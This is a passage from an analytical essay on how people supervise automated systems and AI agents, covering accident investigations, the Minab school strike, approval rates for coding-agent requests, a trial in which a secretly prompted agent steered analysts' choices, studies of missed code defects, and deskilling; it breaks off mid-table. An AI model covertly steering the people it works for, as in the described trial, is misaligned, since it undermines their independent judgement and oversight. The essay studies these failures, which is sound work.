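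The reason she looked away is less certain. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which it linked to systems that seldom fail. But she had put the phone in place before leaving the garage, and the system had handed control back to her about 19 minutes before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and comparing video from her early and late trips might have shown whether her attention faded as she got used to the car. Without that comparison, boredom or a belief that nobody would watch the video explains her behaviour about as well as complacency does.

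The evidence from the *Royal Majesty* divides similarly. Tests after the grounding confirmed that the receiver displayed its warnings properly, so the officers must have read coordinates for hours from a screen that also displayed warnings not to rely on them. That finding doesn't depend on any theory of complacency. The NTSB also suggested that the officers may have stopped using a second source because the GPS had worked well for three and a half years. This explanation fits the second officer poorly, although he made the worst mistakes. He had joined the company on 1 May and had stood watch alone only since 21 May, so he had less than three weeks of his own experience in which to become complacent. He may have copied the habit from his colleagues.

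His response to the lookouts is closer to what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, since he trusted the display over contrary evidence. He was simply dishonest when he told the captain he had seen a buoy that he hadn't.

The findings about design and management are the most reliable because they don't depend on knowing what the operators were thinking. They are also compatible with the findings about attention. In Tempe, either an attentive operator or the Volvo's own braking system would probably have prevented the collision with the pedestrian. The NTSB named the operator in the probable cause and Uber among the contributing factors, but the evidence would have supported giving them equal weight.

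Accidents are also a poor guide to how common the problem is, because investigators seldom study voyages on which officers relied on GPS alone and arrived safely.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, had recommended the site as a target.

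Bloomberg cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review who said that people had relied too much on AI. Erfan (2026) summarises Bloomberg's account in the newsletter *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. In that account, flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts also contributed. The newsletter's headline overstates the account, because AI was one of several causes and the Pentagon had not published the review.

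Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

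The Pentagon had not released its own conclusions by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Its investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

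It is therefore too early to call Minab a case of complacency. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what Maven displayed, what contrary evidence the reviewers could have consulted, and how long they had. If the images were out of date, a diligent analyst using them could have made the same mistake, much as the captain of the *Royal Majesty* did with the hourly plots. Staff cuts may also have left nobody with time to check. Knowing that a human made the final decision doesn't help much, because a person can approve a target without weighing the evidence for it.

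### Approving an agent's requests

Approving a coding agent's requests is usually far less dangerous, and people do it far more often. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users had all requests approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is everything the agent does in response to one message.

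One interpretation is that users become complacent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents' repeated requests lead to approval fatigue. Their position paper relies on other people's studies and on developers' accounts. One developer calls the work "stultifying". Developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct if it passes its tests.

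The amount of output to review makes shortcuts tempting. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each user message led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. At 240 words a minute, reading that once would take ten minutes, not counting the time needed to check it for errors.

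Another interpretation is that users trust the agent because it has proved reliable. If it rarely does harm, fewer checks are worth making, and users with hundreds of sessions behind them know better where the dangers lie. The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months. This could mean that the agent had become more reliable, but it is weak evidence because people were also using the agent for more non-coding work.

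Anthropic favours a third interpretation, that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when needed. Its later figures fit this interpretation. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. People who seemed expert at a task also let the agent do more per message, about 12 actions compared with five for novices. Anthropic's strictest measure of success required concrete evidence such as passing tests. Novices met it in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or above in 28% to 33%.

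The rise in interruptions is the best evidence that experienced users are still watching, but longer turns alone could produce it. Suppose a new user's turns contain five actions and an experienced user's contain 12, as they did for novices and experts. Interrupting 5% of the shorter turns would mean interrupting about 1% of actions, and interrupting 9% of the longer turns would mean about 0.8%. The experienced user would interrupt more turns but a slightly smaller share of actions. Expertise at a task is different from long use of the tool, so the true numbers may differ. Anthropic could test this by publishing interruptions per action.

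The three interpretations can also apply to different users, or to one user at different times. A programmer might rightly approve a hundred requests to read files without checking each one, then approve the deletion of a database out of habit.

### Errors that leave no trace in the logs

The most important missing number is how many harmful actions users approved. An approval rate can't supply it, as three imaginary users show. Each receives 1,000 requests and approves 970 of them:

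| User | Harmful requests received | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the harmful ones | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 29 |
| Refuses anything unfamiliar | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |

All three supervisors approve 97% of requests. One is perfect, one is useless, and one is safe but wastes time on needless refusals. To tell them apart, someone has to judge every request independently, and a log of clicks doesn't contain those judgments.

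Interruptions have the same limitation because users can't interrupt to fix a problem they haven't noticed. They also interrupt for reasons unrelated to errors, such as impatience or a change of plan. A log can record how many seconds passed before someone clicked "approve", but a slow click might mean that the person was reading carefully or was away from the screen.

Anthropic's measures of success can miss errors that users overlook. An AI model assesses from each transcript whether the user achieved their aim, partly using signs such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. If the code contains a security flaw that neither the tests nor the user detects, the session can still count as a success. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happens to the work afterwards, including whether anyone uses the code.

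The link between expertise and success is also weaker evidence of good supervision than it looks. The model bases its expertise ratings partly on what people ask the agent to verify and whether they correct it. It could therefore rate people as less expert because they missed the agent's mistakes, or fail to detect those mistakes itself. The logs don't show how many mistakes people catch, but researchers can measure this in controlled studies by planting faults in an agent's work and counting how many of them reviewers catch. Anthropic has replaced the prompts with an automated check, but these studies are still needed because the check can also miss harmful actions.

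## Do expertise, warnings and incentives protect a supervisor?

A check is worth making when its expected benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes, and each of the usual ways to improve supervision changes one part of that comparison. Expertise makes a check more likely to find the error, and a warning raises the supervisor's estimate of how often the machine is wrong. Payment for accuracy makes the supervisor bear more of the loss from a missed error. A deadline discourages checking because it leaves less time for other work.

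In experiments published in 2026, skill at the task gave people some protection, but researchers detected none from experience with AI tools. Small payments made people more careful, but most of their answers were still wrong when the AI was wrong.

### An agent that took sides

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial that tested this assumption with 50 analysts who practise causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Each analyst used Claude Code to study data on a fictional farming cooperative, estimated how much an advisory service had raised farms' productivity, and recommended whether to expand the service.

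The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, but hadn't defined productivity. Analysts therefore had to make several choices that could each move the estimate by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese technology press account of the trial. A virtual coin toss decided which option the agent would favour for each choice. Under a hidden prompt, the agent had to make the best honest case for that option, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

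| Choice | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight given to each farm | Equal, or more for larger farms | 90% |
| Statistical method | Compare changes before and after enrolment, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or all members | 81% |

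Overall, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The same rate would result if the agent determined 72% of the decisions and analysts made the other 28% independently, choosing its option in half of those by chance. Herdagdelen and colleagues also estimate the effect at 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83.

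In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts also gave way after stating a preference first. In those 38 cases, they changed sides 60% of the time if the agent then disagreed and 6% of the time if it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan, then dropped two parts of it when the agent suggested something else.

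### Influence without error

These results don't show that the analysts made mistakes, because the researchers picked decisions on which a competent analyst could defend either option. Following the agent's suggestion was therefore not overreliance. An analyst with no strong view who did so lost no accuracy and may have saved time.

The influence could still matter a great deal to the board. Suppose the board's threshold is 3%, and each of the four choices moves the estimate one percentage point up or down from 3.5%. If the agent always favours the higher figure and analysts follow it 86% of the time, the estimate passes the threshold in 99% of analyses. If it always favours the lower figure, the estimate passes in only 10%, even though the data are the same and every analyst has made defensible choices.

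In the trial, a separate coin toss set each of the agent's preferences, so they often conflicted. An agent outside the trial has its own preferences, which may be much more consistent. Cornelißen reports that when the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, the researchers raise the risk that many teams using the same model could reach the same conclusion and mistake it for independent agreement.

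The coin flip also determined whether the agent would favour expanding the service, but its effect on the final recommendation was less certain. Among analysts whose agent favoured expansion, 54% recommended it, compared with 36% of those whose agent opposed it. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the difference at 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Each analyst made four earlier choices but only one recommendation, so the trial had a quarter as much data on recommendations. By that stage, analysts also had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, so the agent had less opportunity to persuade them.

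The agent probably influenced many recommendations indirectly, through the earlier choices. Its four assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86% result.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the 50 analysts why they had preferred one option to the other. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They may still have been aware of its influence, since someone persuaded by a good argument would naturally give the argument without saying where it came from. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, which may have been fair if the argument had convinced them.

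The analysts' explanations would still mislead a board that wanted an independent opinion. Their confidence ratings would not help the board either, since analysts who followed the agent on all four choices averaged 71 out of 100 and those who resisted at least once averaged 73.

The trial used one task and invented data, and its analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Someone who knew farming might have had a firmer view on how to measure productivity. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The main limitation is that they told the agent to argue for one side. An agent that presented the best case for both options might have had much less influence.

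Another 11 analysts worked without AI, and six of them made errors that invalidated their results, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. According to 新智元, the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort. Still, the result is a reason not to assume analysts would do better without the agent.

### Programmers and hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch an agent's errors by giving 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In another two it had a visible defect, which made the supplied tests fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, so the code was wrong but still passed the tests.

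One task was to calculate a customer's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or trying a cancelled charge would not expose this defect. A programmer would see it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers traced how far they got with each:

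| Stage | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked for a problem specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects, one with a general check and one by reading the code. In 29 of the 43 failures, they never checked for a problem specific to the task. Many reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work, which looked like supervision but had little chance of finding the defect. In another five cases, they had the evidence but misread it.

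Participants seemed to have some sense of how thoroughly they had checked, but little sense of whether they had checked enough. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed.

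The study is also relevant to whether a company could recognise good supervision from activity logs. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of their time on the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, but a company couldn't confirm that from the logs alone.

The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% of those in another. They also had little at stake, and one said the tasks didn't feel important enough to deserve much effort. Programmers might check more carefully before releasing code that customers depend on, but real projects are much larger and harder to inspect.

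### What skill protects against

The seven advanced programmers in the study fixed 57% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39%, and the six beginners fixed 17%. The trend was statistically significant (p = 0.041), but the advanced and beginner groups were so small that the size of the advantage is uncertain. Even the advanced group left more than two in five defects unfixed. Less skilled participants were no less confident, so confidence would not have been a reliable guide for choosing a reviewer.

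People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at finding defects than people who seldom did. A programmer who knows how refunds work can think of a test for them, but someone who has only used agents a lot may know that agents make mistakes without knowing where to look for this defect.

Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found a similar advantage for skilled people. Twenty professionals with varying data-science expertise used the same agent for a hiring assessment from a large US company, and described their thinking as they worked. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and finished less as a result. An employer who measured only how much people completed would have favoured the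 less careful workers.

Skill did not protect the analysts in Anthropic's trial in the same way. According to IT之家, the agent's influence was not reliably lower among those with more research experience, more education or a higher opinion of their own expertise. With 50 participants, the trial could have missed a modest effect. But there is also good reason to expect a difference, because skill helps a programmer see that code is wrong, and the analysts had no error to see. An analyst who knew more about statistics would have confirmed that the agent's option was defensible.

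Evidence from medicine is harder to interpret. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) extended their 2025 experiment on estimates of tumour-cell content. The pathology experts assessed 20 images on their own, then again with an AI's estimates at least two weeks later. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because a common form of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least that share of tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates a sample with too few tumour cells, the laboratory may miss a mutation and report that there is none.

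The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall. But in 7% of the AI-assisted assessments, an expert who had been right without the AI ended up wrong after seeing its incorrect estimate. The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so the rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong.

Some of those reversals probably had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists often disagree about these estimates, and the same pathologist may give different answers when judging an image twice. The experts always worked alone first and then with the AI, and no comparison group repeated the task without AI. Such a group would have shown how many correct answers changed to wrong ones through ordinary inconsistency.

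Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the AI pulled the experts' estimates, whether or not it was right. They used a statistical model based on weighted averaging:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate.

The weight w ranges from 0, where the expert ignores the AI, to 1, where the expert adopts its answer. Suppose an expert's estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%. With a w of 0.5, the final estimate is 30%, which moves the sample across the 25% threshold. In the experiment, the AI's estimate had almost as much weight as the expert's own.

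Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to give information too much weight because it came first. But in reviewing earlier research, they also note that giving equal weight to independent, well-intentioned advice is generally rational, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way toward the advice. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Equal weighting was therefore a reasonable policy for experts who could not tell good advice from bad, and was harmful only on the images where they could have told the difference.

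Pathologists who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI. This doesn't show that they relied on it more wisely, because an expert who gives less weight to every suggestion avoids some of the AI's errors but also loses some of its corrections. To find out whether experience improves judgement, researchers would need to compare how often experienced and inexperienced pathologists reject wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

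Older research suggests that decision aids may even harm the best experts most. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. This is plausible because an aid that detects less than its user can add little on hard cases and may draw attention away from the right place. But six readers is a very small sample. If the researchers chose them for their high scores without the software, some of the decline would also be expected because top scores are partly luck.

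### Warnings and visible failures

A general warning that a machine can be wrong does little by itself. The programmers knew from their instructions that the supplied tests covered only basic functions, but still missed most of the silent defects. The warning contained no guidance on what to look for, and neither did the explanation of automation bias that failed to reduce omission errors in Skitka and colleagues' cockpit experiments.

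Showing people their own mistakes may be more effective. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues told participants which of their solutions had worked. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They made additional checks in about 92% of cases in both rounds, but more of the second-round checks addressed a problem specific to the task. One participant who had failed a task despite expecting to do well began to suspect a trap and looked more carefully.

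Practice could have produced some of the improvement, because everyone had received the feedback and done three tasks by then. The researchers could have separated the two effects by withholding feedback from half of the participants. Average confidence on silent defects barely changed after the feedback, from 4.17 out of 5 in the first round to 4.09 in the second.

The visible defects acted as a different kind of warning. Seeing the agent fail might be expected to put people on guard, but overall it made no difference. Participants fixed about two in five silent defects whether these came before or after a visible one. The researchers then divided the later cases by how soon the silent defect followed:

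| Order of tasks | Silent defects fixed | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Silent defect straight after the visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) | 12 |
| One correct task in between | 1 of 11 (9%) | 6 |

One interpretation is that a failure makes people vigilant and a single success is enough to make them relax. If so, anyone supervising a reliable machine, such as the radiologist, would have relaxed long before its next error.

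The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. The second row comes from six people, and two or three careless or inexperienced participants could account for much of the difference. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they describe it as suggestive. The 50% rate is also only modestly better than participants' 39% before a visible failure in that round. Most of the contrast comes from the surprisingly low 9%, which a fading memory of the failure doesn't explain, because that would only return the rate to about 39%.

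### Paying people to be right

A supervisor who cannot tell whether a machine is right can sometimes say so instead of approving its answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on whether AI makes people less willing to do this. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI, which the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

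In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. A second experiment used recorded answers, in case technical faults had affected the first. The rates were then 44% and 3%.

The researchers then tested whether money would restore caution. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. Under this rule, a person should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. An experiment with 843 people reminded them of the payments before every question:

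| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

The payments led people with AI to consult it less often, an average of 4.53 times over the six questions instead of 5.27. These people also declined to answer slightly more often and gave more right answers. But even with payment, they declined far less often than people without AI who had nothing at stake. Under the payment rule, the average person with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it.

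Payment raised the rate of declining by 9 percentage points among people without AI and 6 points among people with it. Chance could easily explain this difference, so the data did not support Marcoccia and colleagues' expectation that AI would weaken the effect of payment. The AI's own effect on declining was several times larger than that of payment.

The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared without people asking for it, as it does above many search results. The share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1% without payment, and from 39% to 7% with payment.

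The AI also made participants much more confident. In one experiment, average confidence without payment rose from 30 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100 when people could consult the AI, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. The AI must therefore have replaced some right answers with wrong ones, as well as giving answers to people who had none.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. That conclusion is too strong, because participants didn't know how unreliable this AI was, or even which one it was. The researchers also put the questions to more capable models, which all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. A participant whose own experience of AI had been good could therefore reasonably have expected the advice to be better than a guess. The experiments also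 didn't test how participants would behave with an AI that was usually right.

The payments were also tiny, and nobody's job or reputation was at risk, so larger stakes might have a greater effect. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who were accountable for their accuracy made fewer commission errors. But incentives can improve supervision only if people can act on them. When people in this experiment worked without AI, payment didn't raise their share of right answers, since it couldn't help them remember a detail they had never noticed. It could only encourage them to admit that they didn't know, which is useful in a workplace only if someone else can find the answer.

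### Working against the clock

Most of the experiments let people take their time, which supervisors often can't do. The pathology experiment tested the effect of time pressure by setting a time limit for half of the images. With the limit, experts gave the AI's estimate more weight. They were no more likely to abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth.

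Rosbach and colleagues also found that a time limit made the experts less accurate when they worked alone. The AI reduced that loss on average, but its bad advice did more damage under time pressure. In the earlier research they review, one study found that people relied on automation more when short of time, and another found that they relied on it less.

The programming study indirectly suggests how much time careful checking may take. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra five minutes went on repairing the code rather than finding the problem. The experiment had no deadline, so it can't show how many of the 28 successful repairs participants would have made if an employer had allowed only six minutes per task.

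## Does supervising a machine wear away the skill to supervise it?

Skilled programmers caught more of a coding agent's hidden defects than beginners did. If working with AI erodes that kind of skill, the protection will weaken over time, and newcomers may never gain it. Deskilling means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work. It is easy to confuse with a drop in attention, which can make people perform badly while their skill is intact. Each claim needs different evidence:

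| Claim | A good test | Once the machine is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Practised skills fade | Test skilled people without the machine, before and after a long period of using it, alongside similar people who never used it | Performance stays low until they practise again |
| New skills never form | Choose at random which learners get the machine, then test everyone without it | Performance is low because they never learned |
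| Attention drops while the machine is in use | Compare the same people when they have or expect its help and when they don't | Performance soon recovers |

Medical writers have names for some of these. The review *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* calls the loss of chances to learn "upskilling inhibition". Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* reports a blunter term, "never-skilled", and uses "mis-skilled" for trainees who pick up an AI's errors.

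### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the endoscopists still did many examinations without it.

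The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced with those in the three months after. The share in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Endoscopists found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at the same rate as before, about six per 100 examinations.

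A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI. Busier endoscopists may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower, but they didn't know the reason for the examination in 37% of patients.

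The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall fall would have been about two percentage points instead of six. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at centres with high initial rates could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results are followed by more ordinary ones.

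With the AI on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, more than without it in the same period but less than before they started using it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower both of the later rates, or the endoscopists may have become less careful and the AI made up for only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation, and suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison groups had already got worse from using it.

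Even if the AI caused the whole decline, the decline is weak evidence that skill had faded. Nearly half of the later examinations were unaided, and skill built over decades is unlikely to decay in three months of such regular practice. Reduced effort is a more plausible explanation. The researchers suggest that clinicians become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible", and cite a mammography study in which detection fell when readers expected AI support.

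### When the AI was taken away

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing for a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table gives the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

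| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was detectably worse after using AI than before. The less experienced group seemed to keep some of its gain, but this lasting gain disappeared when the researchers accounted for which endoscopist did each examination. Three of that group's seven endoscopists, all with below-average detection rates at the start, did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. AI helped these doctors while it was on, and there was no sign that it taught them anything or stopped them learning.

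The trial can't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. They also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced endoscopists were still learning, and nearly two years of ordinary improvement could have hidden some deskilling.

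Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may be temporary, with attention falling and then recovering. But the two studies used different software and measures of success, so comparing them can't settle the matter. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen's team also discusses, found that unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, though ordinary learning could have hidden a loss there too.

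The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in medicine in only one study, the Polish one. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, writes that this study shows how quickly AI can erode human abilities, a stronger claim than its design can support. Three of the study's authors were more cautious, describing the work as "hypothesis-generating" when they replied to letters in the journal.

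### What pilots forget and what they keep

Aviation has had automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with various systems turned off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows pilots what control movements to make) turned off. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer.

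The pilots' ability to read the instruments and handle the controls had mostly survived. None strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude when flying the approach to landing by hand. They did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, so the trouble was keeping track of where they were and what came next.

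The researchers also secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots, then made instruments fail. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many failed to work out what it was or to act in time. When the altimeter failed, five pilots never checked it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five drifted off their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off at least four times.

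Bainbridge had expected both manual skills and rarely used knowledge to fade, but these pilots had trouble mainly with the thinking. Casner and colleagues tested them only once, so some may always have been poor navigators. Better evidence of forgetting comes from a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner's team describes. Participants learned to fly on instruments, stopped flying for four months, and were then tested again. Their handling of the controls held up well, while their memory for procedures and other mental skills deteriorated significantly. However, they had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots spend hundreds of hours a year watching the automation navigate.

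Casner and colleagues asked the 747 pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. The more often a pilot's mind wandered from the flight, the more navigation errors the pilot made (a correlation of 0.56) and the more stall warnings the pilot set off (0.76). The researchers suggest that following the automation closely helps pilots keep their mental skills. If so, complacency could cause deskilling as well as missed errors, because a pilot who stops following the route also stops practising navigation. The correlations can't establish this, since pilots who navigate badly may also find the automation harder to follow.

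Lenharo describes a similar case in office work, from a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. By the time the accountants in the study lost an automated system they had used for more than a decade, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Engineers learning with an assistant

Researchers can more easily test whether skills form in the first place, because they can randomly assign who learns with a machine. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a trial by Shen and Tamkin of 52 mostly junior software engineers who had to learn Trio, a Python library. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to write two features with it. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

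Engineers who had used the AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though Anthropic describes it as "17% lower". The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain. The largest gap was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, which a programmer must do when reviewing an AI's work. Engineers without AI made more errors during the task, and the researchers think that fixing them taught these engineers how to debug.

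Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
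| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as engineers without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. The engineers chose their own approach, and those who wanted to know how the code worked may have been more able or more curious to begin with, so we can't conclude from this gap that asking for explanations prevents the harm.

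The quiz also came straight after the task, and the researchers had encouraged everyone to work as fast as possible. An engineer who learned little about Trio in half an hour might pick it up over the following month. The trial is good evidence that AI can slow learning, but researchers would have to follow junior engineers for years to find out whether some never learn to debug.

### When AI teaches

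Other trials have produced different results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several, including these four:

| Trial | Participants | Effect of AI on later work or knowledge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Scores lower by 0.74 standard deviations |
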